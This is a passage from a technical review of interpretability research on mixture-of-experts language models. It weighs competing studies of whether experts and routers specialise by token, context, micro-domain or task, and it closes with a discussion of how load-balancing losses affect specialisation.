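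Lasy and colleagues measured how much of the routing token identity can explain. They predicted which experts would run from the current token alone, from the current and previous tokens, and from SAE latents. The average F1 scores, for one layer near the middle of gpt-oss-20b and a somewhat later one in OLMoE, were:

| Information used | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
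| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| SAE latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Token identity predicts routing fairly well in OLMoE but poorly in gpt-oss-20b. The latents, which also reflect context, predict routing better in both models, so neither can be routing by token alone.

### Similar vectors get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace all such patterns to the fact that an ordinary router is a single matrix, $R$. Tokens with similar vectors, or hidden states, must therefore get similar scores. For two tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$,

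$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\Pi \rVert\, \lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert \;+\; \lVert R(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert$$

The left-hand side is the distance between the two lists of scores. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the model's hidden states, and $I - \Pi$ keeps the rest. The factor $\lVert R\Pi \rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a vector that lies along the main directions. So if two tokens are close along the main directions and differ little elsewhere, their scores must be close.

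On this account, tokens from texts about law and chemistry go to different experts because they have different hidden states. The specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and the router adds none of its own.

The bound by itself is little evidence that routing follows meaning. It would hold even for a router with random weights, since every linear map sends nearby points to nearby points. The bound was also loose in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model with 64 routed experts per layer, where the actual differences in scores were far below the limit.

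The converse is false, because tokens with very different vectors can get the same scores. For example, a router with the rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ gives both $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 50)$ the scores 2 and 1. In a real router, changing the vector along many directions leaves the scores unchanged, because the router has far fewer rows than the vector has entries. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage, but the bound supports only the claim that they are sufficient.

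Strictly speaking, even the second half applies to scores, not to the choice of experts. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts score 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change can swap them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested how sensitive the ranking is by keeping only the main 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in one layer's hidden states. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. So directions that contribute little to the hidden states can determine which lower-ranked experts run.

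To test the account on real text, they compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web passages, using the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too, as the mathematics predicts. They then compared 100 web passages with 100 mathematical ones. The more similar two passages' average hidden states were, the more similar their use of experts. Pairs from different sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source, which would explain the domain patterns in earlier studies.

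### Does the same word go to the same experts?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The two occurrences shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later ones. They found the same pattern for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. This fits the geometric account, since a token's hidden state depends mostly on the token itself in early layers, and attention adds more context in later ones.

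These examples conflict with the context-independent routing in OpenMoE, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training. Too little training may be part of the explanation, but OLMoE was trained on about five trillion tokens and its routing still depends heavily on token identity. One word and one sentence are also too few to show how strongly context affects routing in general.

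### Three cases that resist interpretation

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that these patterns become hard to interpret when researchers look at individual problems instead of whole datasets. They studied 60 models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics contest. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. Experts in different models don't correspond to one another, so they presumably ran all the solutions through the same MoE.

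When two different models solved the same problem, the routing of their solutions overlapped by about 60 percent. The overlap was roughly the same when one model solved two different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem twice. Routing therefore depends about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solves.

This is weaker evidence against routing by meaning than it may seem. An overlap of 60 percent is fairly high on this measure, because two sets of 20 experts must share 15 to reach it. The texts were also all about contest mathematics, so the comparison couldn't show whether mathematics uses different experts from history. A model's notation, phrasing and habits of reasoning are recognizable properties of its text, so routing that follows them is meaningful, even though it isn't routing by topic.

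The second case compares prompts with answers in Ling-mini, another MoE. Pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the language in which to solve a contest problem, used nearly identical experts. Once the model began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts alone did not predict which. This is a good reason to study routing on generated text as well as prompts, but it is also what one would expect if routing followed content, because two such prompts consist mostly of the same words while their answers may share hardly any.

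The third case, which is harder to explain away, comes from later layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a question from a difficult exam and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost exactly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 percent. But it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, so the other 20 experts matter during generation.

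They suspect that the model's fixed way of starting an answer causes this. In their examples, the analysis of both a summary task and an exam question begins with "We need to". If the last layers mainly prepare the output, prompts on any subject may have similar hidden states there. This would fit the finding that routing in OLMoE's later layers tracks the next token. Consistent with this explanation, removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and a version of ERNIE-4.5 without reasoning training showed nothing comparable. Near-identical routing in deep layers is therefore not a general property of MoE models. However, an expert's tokens may have little in common on the surface because they share an expected output instead.

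### A standing committee of experts

An analyst cannot treat an expert as a subject expert if it runs on every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for such experts using MMLU questions grouped into nine subject areas. They averaged the router weight each expert received in each area. An expert was a candidate for its layer's "standing committee" if it ranked among the top $k$ in at least 80 percent of areas. From the candidates, they selected those that best combined a high average rank with little variation between areas.

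| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of router weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 1 to 3 | 14.5% to 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 1 to 4 | 20.4% to 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1 to 5 | 14.2% to 67.0% |

The top experts overlapped by about 87 percent between subject areas on average, so in a model with $k = 8$, two areas typically shared seven or all eight of their top experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two additional experts that run on every token, which its designers included to take over common work, but a committee still formed among its other experts. Committee members often received words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" in several subject areas, while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, and that other experts provide specialist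 knowledge.

The main weakness is that, by default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, and the model's next task is always to choose a letter, so similar routing at that token is unsurprising. It also doesn't necessarily contradict the domain patterns in OLMoE, because Muennighoff and colleagues counted all tokens and compared sources as different as scientific papers and code.

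Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with a large share of the weight. This suggests that concentration is not specific to exam questions, although the test grouped texts by language and not by subject. But most of the committee members were different. The web-text results list 28 committee places across 14 layers, and only eight of those experts were also in the MMLU committee for the same layer. In six layers, the two committees had no members in common. The total overlap is still greater than chance would produce, but the committees change with the type of text, so they are not a fixed core of the model.

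When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the layer. The proportion of questions without an answer rose from 3 percent to more than 35 percent. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with removing other experts that run equally often, so the damage could just reflect how heavily the model uses the committee's experts at that position.

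Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain this geometrically too. They say committee experts probably respond to what the hidden states of different texts have in common, such as syntax.

### Does a geometric explanation rule out meaning?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding expert specialization is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, and may be harder because different hidden states can activate the same experts. This is a good reason not to assume that each expert has a topic, but it doesn't show that routing is meaningless. Researchers treat directions in hidden states as features. If one direction represents French text and an expert's row in the router lines up with it, that expert will tend to run on French, so its routing would be both geometric and easy to interpret.

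Under the geometric account, whether routing follows meaning therefore depends on whether the hidden states represent concepts that people recognize, and whether each expert's row picks out one of those concepts or a mixture. The evidence on the first question is encouraging, since SAE latents, many of which people can describe, predict routing well in the comparison by Lasy and colleagues. The bound provides no evidence on the second, because a row can give high scores to both chess moves and river names even if each has its own clear direction.

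Routing by domain can also affect accuracy. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, studied MoE models that accept images and often fail at mathematics problems shown as pictures, even when they can solve the same problems as text. They defined an expert as mathematical if the share of tokens on which it ran was at least 30 percentage points higher for school mathematics problems than for general instructions. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, these experts were mostly in the middle layers. The more an image version of the problems changed routing in those layers, the lower the model's accuracy. Raising the router's scores for mathematical experts improved results on complex visual reasoning tasks by up to 3.17 percent. The definition may partly select experts that respond to arithmetic vocabulary, but the improvement suggests that these experts help solve the problems.

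Ordinary training does not specifically reward routing that matches human categories. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compared models trained with the usual prediction loss, with added load balancing, and with a further loss that rewards sending each task to its own expert. Only the last produced a clear match between tasks and experts, and accuracy was about the same. This agrees with Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who do not expect routing to follow human distinctions unless training includes an explicit objective for it. But this loss requires someone to define the tasks in advance, while ordinary routers can pick up distinctions that nobody has labeled.

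## Are experts in ordinary models already monosemantic?

Even if a router responds to directions that people can recognize, it may still send each expert a mixture of unrelated tokens. Two teams with papers at the same 2026 machine learning conference disagree about how often this happens. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts in ordinary MoE models are already interpretable, both as individual neurons and as whole experts. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the routing to such experts is highly polysemantic. Both teams studied OLMoE-1B-7B, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

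### Finding a concept in one neuron

Herbst and colleagues started with neurons. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how few neurons are enough to detect a concept. (The $k$ here counts neurons, not experts.) Take the concept "this token is a verb", and let $y = 1$ for verbs and $y = 0$ for other tokens. Neuron $j$, with activation $h_j$, gets the score

$$a_j = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 0] \,\big|$$

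which is the difference between its average activation on verbs and on everything else. The $k$ neurons with the highest scores become the inputs to a logistic regression, a simple classifier, and its F1 score on new tokens shows how well those neurons detect verbs. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the model has concentrated the concept in that neuron. If the score keeps climbing as $k$ grows, the concept is spread over many.

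Herbst and colleagues studied six MoE models and six dense ones using 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of code such as loops and comments, and 10 surface properties such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept and each $k$ from 1 to 64, they trained a probe on every layer of the dense models and every expert in the MoE models, then kept the best probe.

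A single neuron in an expert often detected a concept almost perfectly. Dense models did worse, and the gap was widest for single neurons ($k = 1$). This suggests that dense models represent many of the same concepts but spread them over more neurons. The pattern held for all four groups of concepts.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether MoE models do better only because they have more parameters. They compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active ones. OLMoE still scored higher. Among the MoE models, scores rose as routing became sparser, from Mixtral (active-expert ratio 0.25) to Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.06). Chaudhari and colleagues had reported the same trend in toy models. Herbst and colleagues infer that the industry's move toward sparser routing is making models more monosemantic.

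### How much of the score belongs to the neuron?

The probes for MoE models saw only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert. Herbst and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure what happens inside the expert, and they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But the filter can also raise the F1 score directly. They balanced positive and negative examples before filtering and describe no rebalancing afterwards. If a fraction $p$ of the remaining tokens has the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has precision $p$ and recall 1, so

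$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

A classifier that ignores the neurons scores 0.67 when $p = 0.5$, but 0.95 if the router sends an expert mostly verbs, so that $p = 0.9$. Choosing the best expert for each concept favors experts with such unbalanced samples. A high score may therefore show that the router, rather than a neuron, separates verbs from other words.

Picking the best expert for each concept also gives MoE models many more chances at a high score. OLMo-7B had 32 candidate layers, while OLMoE had 1,024 candidate experts. The trend with sparser routing has the same problem, because Mixtral had 256 candidates and Qwen3-30B-A3B had 6,144. Sparser models also had smaller filtered samples. An average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, leaving 78 for testing, and the best of thousands of scores on samples that small will be partly luck.

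A simple check would score each neuron on all 5,000 tokens, counting its activation as zero whenever its expert doesn't run. The chess comparison in the MoE-X paper did something similar, and an ordinary MoE also scored higher than a dense model there. The direction of the result is therefore probably right, though its size is uncertain.

Another weakness of the OLMo comparison is that it doesn't isolate routing as the cause. OLMoE has about a million neurons and OLMo-7B about 350,000, so the result also fits the theory that extra neurons reduce sharing. The models' training data differed too. Mankash and colleagues used a better control by training their dense and MoE models on the same 10 billion tokens, but they scored output coordinates rather than neurons.

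Finally, a neuron can detect a concept well and still be polysemantic. Suppose a neuron is active on every verb and also on chess moves, and chess moves make up 1 percent of the other tokens in a balanced sample. Its precision for verbs is still 99 percent. The probes measure how concentrated a concept is, which is related to but different from whether the neuron has other meanings.

### Labels for whole experts

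Herbst and colleagues then labeled about 1,100 whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran two million tokens of text through each model in 32-token sequences. For each expert, they kept the 40 sequences in which its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, peaked highest. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output promoted most, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.

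To test the label, a language model judged whether it fit ten more of the expert's top sequences and ten top sequences from other experts in the same layer. Most experts had an F1 score above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

The labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, another completes the terminology of role-playing games, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than in broad subjects or in processing particular tokens.

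Some experts look less monosemantic. One ERNIE expert's label covers the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions, and another's covers algebraic variables and Japanese honorifics. Other labels are too broad to tell experts apart. Three experts in the same early layer of ERNIE have almost identical labels about fragments from the middle of proper nouns and technical terms.

The lowest scores mostly came from labels that were too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labeled as completing abbreviations because 11 of its 20 examples were "i.e.". But it also completed "jungle" from "j" and was active in file paths and web addresses. Herbst and colleagues treat the narrow label as a mistake by the labeling model. The expert could also have several roles, with the most common one dominating its examples.

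An average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label depends only on its peak outputs in 40 sequences. Herbst and colleagues have a good reason to focus on the strongest outputs, since an expert matters only insofar as it changes the residual stream. However, an expert's moderate outputs, added up over all those tokens, could matter more than its few strongest ones.

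### From trigger to target

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels predict behavior on new text, using ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. A language model wrote 20 short prompts from each label, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room".

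They then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. In most cases the labeled expert came first or was among the top eight. On control prompts written for other experts, the labeled expert did not run in 80 percent of cases.

OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so ranking in the top eight mostly means that the expert ran. The expert usually did run on prompts written from its label, which is informative because chance would give one in eight. The control figure is unremarkable, because an average expert is idle on 87.5 percent of tokens anyway. The test traced contributions without removing any expert, so it doesn't show how much the model's prediction depended on the labeled one.

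More importantly, the test doesn't show that most of an expert's tokens fit its label. The prompts came from the labels, so the test shows only that tokens fitting the label go to the expert. An expert that closes brackets and also handles the names of spices could pass easily, because no prompt would mention spices.

### Broad inputs, narrow outputs

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without written labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones. They then compared the expert's distribution over clusters, $P_i$, with the layer's average distribution, $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

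$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. Herbst and colleagues computed it once for the tokens the router sent to the expert and once for the tokens the expert promoted. Three OLMoE experts that they studied in detail had these scores:

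| Expert's label | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing game terms | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In OLMoE's late layers, experts generally scored much higher on promoted tokens with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Some increase is almost inevitable, because merging clusters can hide differences between distributions but not create them. Zhuo and colleagues object that the result also depends on a few hand-picked cluster counts. Still, a sevenfold rise like the bracket expert's is hard to explain if that expert favors all parts of a broad subject equally.

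The first column shows that the bracket expert receives a nearly average mix of tokens, and the role-playing expert receives mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into". Neither expert looks specialized from the tokens it receives, although both promote narrow sets of words. Lasy and colleagues examined which tokens are routed to experts.

### The superposed specialization hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues use the term "micro-domains" for the fine-grained topics, constructions and patterns in text. There are far more of these than experts in a layer, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. Lasy and colleagues instead defend the superposed specialization hypothesis, under which an expert's micro-domains are largely unrelated. The name extends the idea of superposition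 from dimensions to experts.

Their main argument is that features can share neurons with little interference if they rarely occur together, as in the toy models. A router that minimizes interference should therefore assign acids and sonnets to the same expert, rather than acids and metals. Lasy and colleagues add that load balancing also encourages such pairings when it acts on small batches of text.

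The argument leaves out the benefits of grouping related material. Acids and metals may need some of the same computation, which one expert could do once for both. If they are in separate experts, a token that involves both also uses two of its $k$ places. Mixed experts might still be efficient, but whether they are more efficient than coherent ones depends on how much computation related topics share.

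### Twenty latents per expert

In the cluster test, Lasy and colleagues represented each expert's micro-domains by the 20 SAE latents that most supported the router's choice of that expert. A language model described each latent, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The researchers then counted how many groups each expert's 20 latents fell into.

The count should be 1 for a single coherent domain. For a random draw from 50 equal groups, it would be

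$$50 \left[ 1 - \left( \tfrac{49}{50} \right)^{20} \right] \approx 16.6$$

because each group has a probability of $(49/50)^{20}$ of being missed by all 20 latents. OLMoE's average of 10.8 came from its last layer, and a late layer of gpt-oss-20b gave 11.3. Both are about a third of the way from the random count to a single domain, so experts are somewhat coherent but far from having one subject.

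A count of 1 is too strict a standard, though. With only 50 groups for all of language, an expert on medicine might still have latents in separate groups for drug names, anatomy, units of measurement and citations. The selection rule may also raise the count. Lasy and colleagues assigned each latent to at most one expert, so if several experts respond to legal text, the legal latents must be divided among them. However, an unequal distribution of latents over the groups lowers the count expected by chance, which brings the observed counts closer to random. It would be useful to also have the count for sets of latents that people agree belong to one domain.

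The descriptions also cover what is in the text, not what the expert does with it. For example, the latents that predict the bracket expert might describe matrices, subscripts and chemical formulas, which would fall into several groups even if the expert did the same thing in every case.

Lasy and colleagues also predicted routing from only the most active latents on each token. In the same late layer of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score rose from 0.28 with one latent to 0.62 with eight and 0.79 with 128. They read this as a sign of polysemantic routing. The result shows that routing depends on many features, but these could all indicate a single concept. For example, a router might recognize a legal contract from its vocabulary, numbering and formal tone.

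### RouterInterp

Lasy and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method for describing experts, called RouterInterp. Instead of looking for one theme, it first finds the latents that lead the router to choose an expert. It does this with a margin,

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's router score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among all the other experts. The expert runs if the margin is positive. If an expert scores 1.4 and the eighth-best of its rivals scores 1.1, its margin in OLMoE is 0.3, and removing a latent that contributes 0.5 to the margin would keep the expert from running.

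RouterInterp estimates each latent's contribution from the gradient of the margin, which avoids removing the latents one at a time:

$$c_{if} = z_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

Here $z_f$ is the activation of latent $f$, and $d_f$ is the direction it stands for. The method keeps latents whose positive contributions are larger on tokens where the expert runs than on tokens where it doesn't. For each of 45 latents, a language model then reads passages in which the latent is active, some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. It writes a single description from these passages, merging similar patterns and keeping unrelated ones separate.

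Lasy and colleagues picked one expert in gpt-oss-20b at random. Its description covers bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. These have no obvious subject in common.

A second language model then used each expert's description to judge 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it did not. Lasy and colleagues also ran the method of Herbst and colleagues through this test, with these average F1 scores:

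| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Herbst and colleagues' method gave 19 percent of OLMoE's experts labels so narrow that they scored zero. People who judged 150 of the examples agreed with the scoring model 86 percent of the time and with each other 81 percent of the time, so the scorer was about as reliable as a person.

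The comparison puts the shorter labels at a disadvantage. Lasy and colleagues used the original labeling prompt, which allows at most 12 words, hardly enough to list four unrelated roles, while RouterInterp's descriptions have no length limit. Another of their baselines, which described experts from ordinary routed passages without a word limit, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so part of RouterInterp's lead over the short labels probably comes from the longer format. The remaining gap supports the idea that latents help uncover roles that a general reading of the passages misses.

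RouterInterp's scores are also modest. On gpt-oss-20b, a version of the method found 64 percent of the passages in which an expert ran, and the expert ran in 47 percent of the passages the method flagged. Even a long list of roles therefore leaves much of the routing unexplained.

### Why the F1 scores are not comparable

It might seem that Herbst and colleagues' method scored above 0.8 in their own test and then collapsed to 0.31 in an independent one. Much of that drop could come from the tests themselves. In the original test half the examples were positive, while in the later one only 15 percent were. A scorer that always answers "active" gets $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Scorers that do real work also lose points:

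| Scorer | 10 positive, 10 negative | 15 positive, 85 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Right on 80% of each group | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Right on 95% of each group | 0.95 | 0.85 |

In the middle row, the scorer finds 12 of the 15 positive passages but also flags 17 of the 85 negative ones, so most of its positive answers are wrong. The same label could therefore score 0.80 in one test and 0.55 in the other. In the opposite direction, RouterInterp's average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b correspond to an F1 score of roughly 0.72 on balanced examples.

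The tests also use different positive examples. Herbst and colleagues drew them from an expert's strongest outputs, while Lasy and colleagues drew them from all passages in which the expert ran, however little it contributed. The later scorer was also instructed to require a specific match between a token's context and the description, while the original scorer accepted a general fit. Only scores from the same test can be compared, and in those comparisons RouterInterp explains routing better. Neither paper tested RouterInterp on an expert's strongest outputs, where the shorter labels might do better.

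### How far can both be right?

The two papers hardly conflict about neurons. Lasy and colleagues state that experts could represent their features monosemantically even if routing is polysemantic. Their interference argument partly predicts this, since an expert with unrelated micro-domains has less interference.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), supports the view that neurons are specialized while experts are mixed. They studied six MoE models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each domain, they ranked the neurons in every layer by how much each added to the residual stream, taking the router's weight into account, and kept the top 6.25 percent. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different domains.

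Zhou and colleagues then found that, for each domain, 13 to 23 percent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons important only for that domain. Together these experts contained 66 to 83 percent of those neurons, and the router also favored them on text from that domain. Most experts still served several domains. Zhou and colleagues argue that this explains why some studies find routing by domain while others find no clear boundaries between experts.

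Their categories are too broad to show whether a neuron has one meaning, since a neuron important for medicine could respond to dosages, Latin endings and much else. Format also affects which neurons rank highest, as samples of multiple-choice questions and free text from the same domain shared only 35 percent of their top neurons.

The real disagreement is over whether one short label can describe what a whole expert does, as Herbst and colleagues hold. Zhuo and colleagues measured every expert's contribution, not just its strongest outputs, and their results fall between the two positions. They count an expert as dominating an SAE latent if it accounts for at least a fifth of the latent's activation, averaged over many tokens. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62 percent of latents had exactly one dominant expert, so experts do divide the work. But with more than a million latents and 128 experts,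 each expert dominated about 9,000 latents on average.

Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe up to 2,000 of these latents per expert, and found that for most experts the descriptions centered on a few themes. They illustrate this with word clouds for the Java and front-end web experts and for one on geography and weather. This is less coherence than Herbst and colleagues claim, but more than the example of bruises and diodes suggests. Word clouds can exaggerate coherence, because they show the most common words in large type and make rare roles hard to see.

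Part of the difference may come from where the SAEs sit. Lasy and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream before the layer, which contains the router's input, while Zhuo and colleagues trained theirs on the MoE layer's output. An expert with mixed inputs and a narrower range of outputs would look polysemantic in the first study and fairly coherent in the second. The bracket expert fits this description. Lasy and colleagues raise the possibility that experts group tokens that need similar processing, even if the tokens have little else in common. If that is the general pattern, "closes brackets" could be a good summary of an expert whose routed tokens come from dozens of unrelated contexts.

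But an expert could also have many separate roles and a label that describes only the most prominent one. Existing results don't distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody has compared an expert's effect on tokens that fit its label with its effect on the other tokens it receives.

### An experiment that could decide

The missing test would remove experts and measure the damage. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, by Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), describes a procedure it could follow. They studied Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters, and used routing data to choose six families of 16 experts: three for languages and three for mathematics, code and general reasoning. Before removing anything, they recorded what each family was supposed to do. A family passed if removing it did more damage in its own area than removing random experts did, and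 at least three times as much damage there as in any other area.

Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, compared with 0.43 on English, the next most affected language. Other results depended on the measurement. The mathematics family seemed selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but removing it also harmed general reasoning when they measured accuracy.

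This result does little to settle the dispute, because neither side claims that experts specialize in subjects as broad as mathematics. Each family also appears to be a set of expert numbers, and the researchers removed the experts with those numbers from every layer at once. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so the procedure could have missed modules within single layers.

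A decisive experiment would use the same safeguards on single experts in OLMoE, where both methods have already produced descriptions. The researchers would fix each expert's short label in advance and collect a random sample of all the tokens it receives from new text. They would then set the expert's output to zero on one token at a time, leaving the other experts' weights unchanged, and record how much the model's predictions changed. The key number would be

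$$\text{share explained by the label} = \frac{\text{total change on tokens that fit the label}}{\text{total change on all tokens the expert receives}}$$

Suppose 10 percent of an expert's tokens fit its label. If those tokens account for 80 percent of the total change, the label describes the expert's main function and its other tokens hardly matter, as Herbst and colleagues' account implies. If they account for about 10 percent, the label describes one function among many, as Lasy and colleagues would expect.

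The researchers would also need to compare which words become less likely in each case. If removing the bracket expert always makes closing brackets less likely, whether the text is about matrices or chemistry, the expert has one task despite its mixed inputs. If removing it makes brackets less likely in one context and spice names less likely in another, the expert is polysemantic in its output as well as its routing.

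## Does load balancing prevent meaningful experts?

Lasy and colleagues attribute part of the mixing they found in experts to load balancing, a correction used in training nearly all MoE models. Without it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that starts with slightly higher scores runs on more tokens, so training improves it faster, and the router then sends it even more because doing so lowers the prediction loss. Experts that never run get no updates and cannot catch up. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov call this routing collapse and note that it leaves many experts almost idle (*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, 2026). Uneven use also slows training, because large models spread their experts over many GPUs and the other GPUs must wait for the busiest one.

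### The standard loss

The usual correction adds a penalty to the prediction loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which expert $i$ runs, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ before it selects the top $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are four experts, with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. If expert 1 runs on 70 percent of tokens with an average probability of 0.4, and the others each run on 10 percent with an average probability of 0.2, the loss is $4 \times (0.28 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 1.36$. If all four were used equally, it would be 1. Training cannot adjust $f_i$ directly, because an expert either runs or does not, so it adjusts $P_i$ instead. The loss pushes down each $P_i$ in proportion to $f_i$, so the push is seven times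 as strong for expert 1 as for each of the others.

The effect of load balancing on specialization depends on which tokens $f_i$ and $P_i$ are computed over. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and $k = 8$, and a batch contains one Python file of 4,096 tokens. The router makes $4{,}096 \times 8 = 32{,}768$ assignments, so perfect balance gives each expert 512, or an eighth of the Python tokens. If the next batch is a legal contract, every expert runs on an eighth of that too. The router therefore cannot send more Python to some experts than to others.

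A larger batch removes this obstacle. Suppose it holds 1,024 texts of the same length, of which 128 are Python files. Each expert's even share is now $1{,}024 \times 512 = 524{,}288$ assignments, and the Python files contain $128 \times 4{,}096 = 524{,}288$ tokens. Eight experts could run on every Python token and no other tokens, and the load would still be even.

Balancing load within a single file also allows some meaningful specialization. One expert can handle indentation and another closing brackets, as long as each gets its 512 tokens. The rule mainly prevents experts from specializing by subject, which may be one reason early studies found experts for punctuation and word classes more easily than experts for topics.

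### Balancing over more text

Training frameworks split each global batch into micro-batches, one per GPU, and many frameworks compute the load-balancing loss separately within each micro-batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that a micro-batch usually holds only a few sequences, often from a single domain. They had the GPUs share their counts of how often each expert ran, so that $f_i$ covered many more sequences. When there were too few GPUs to cover the whole global batch at once, they used a buffer to add up the counts over successive steps.

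| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 3.4 billion | 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 |
| 15 billion | 2.54 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43 billion | 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

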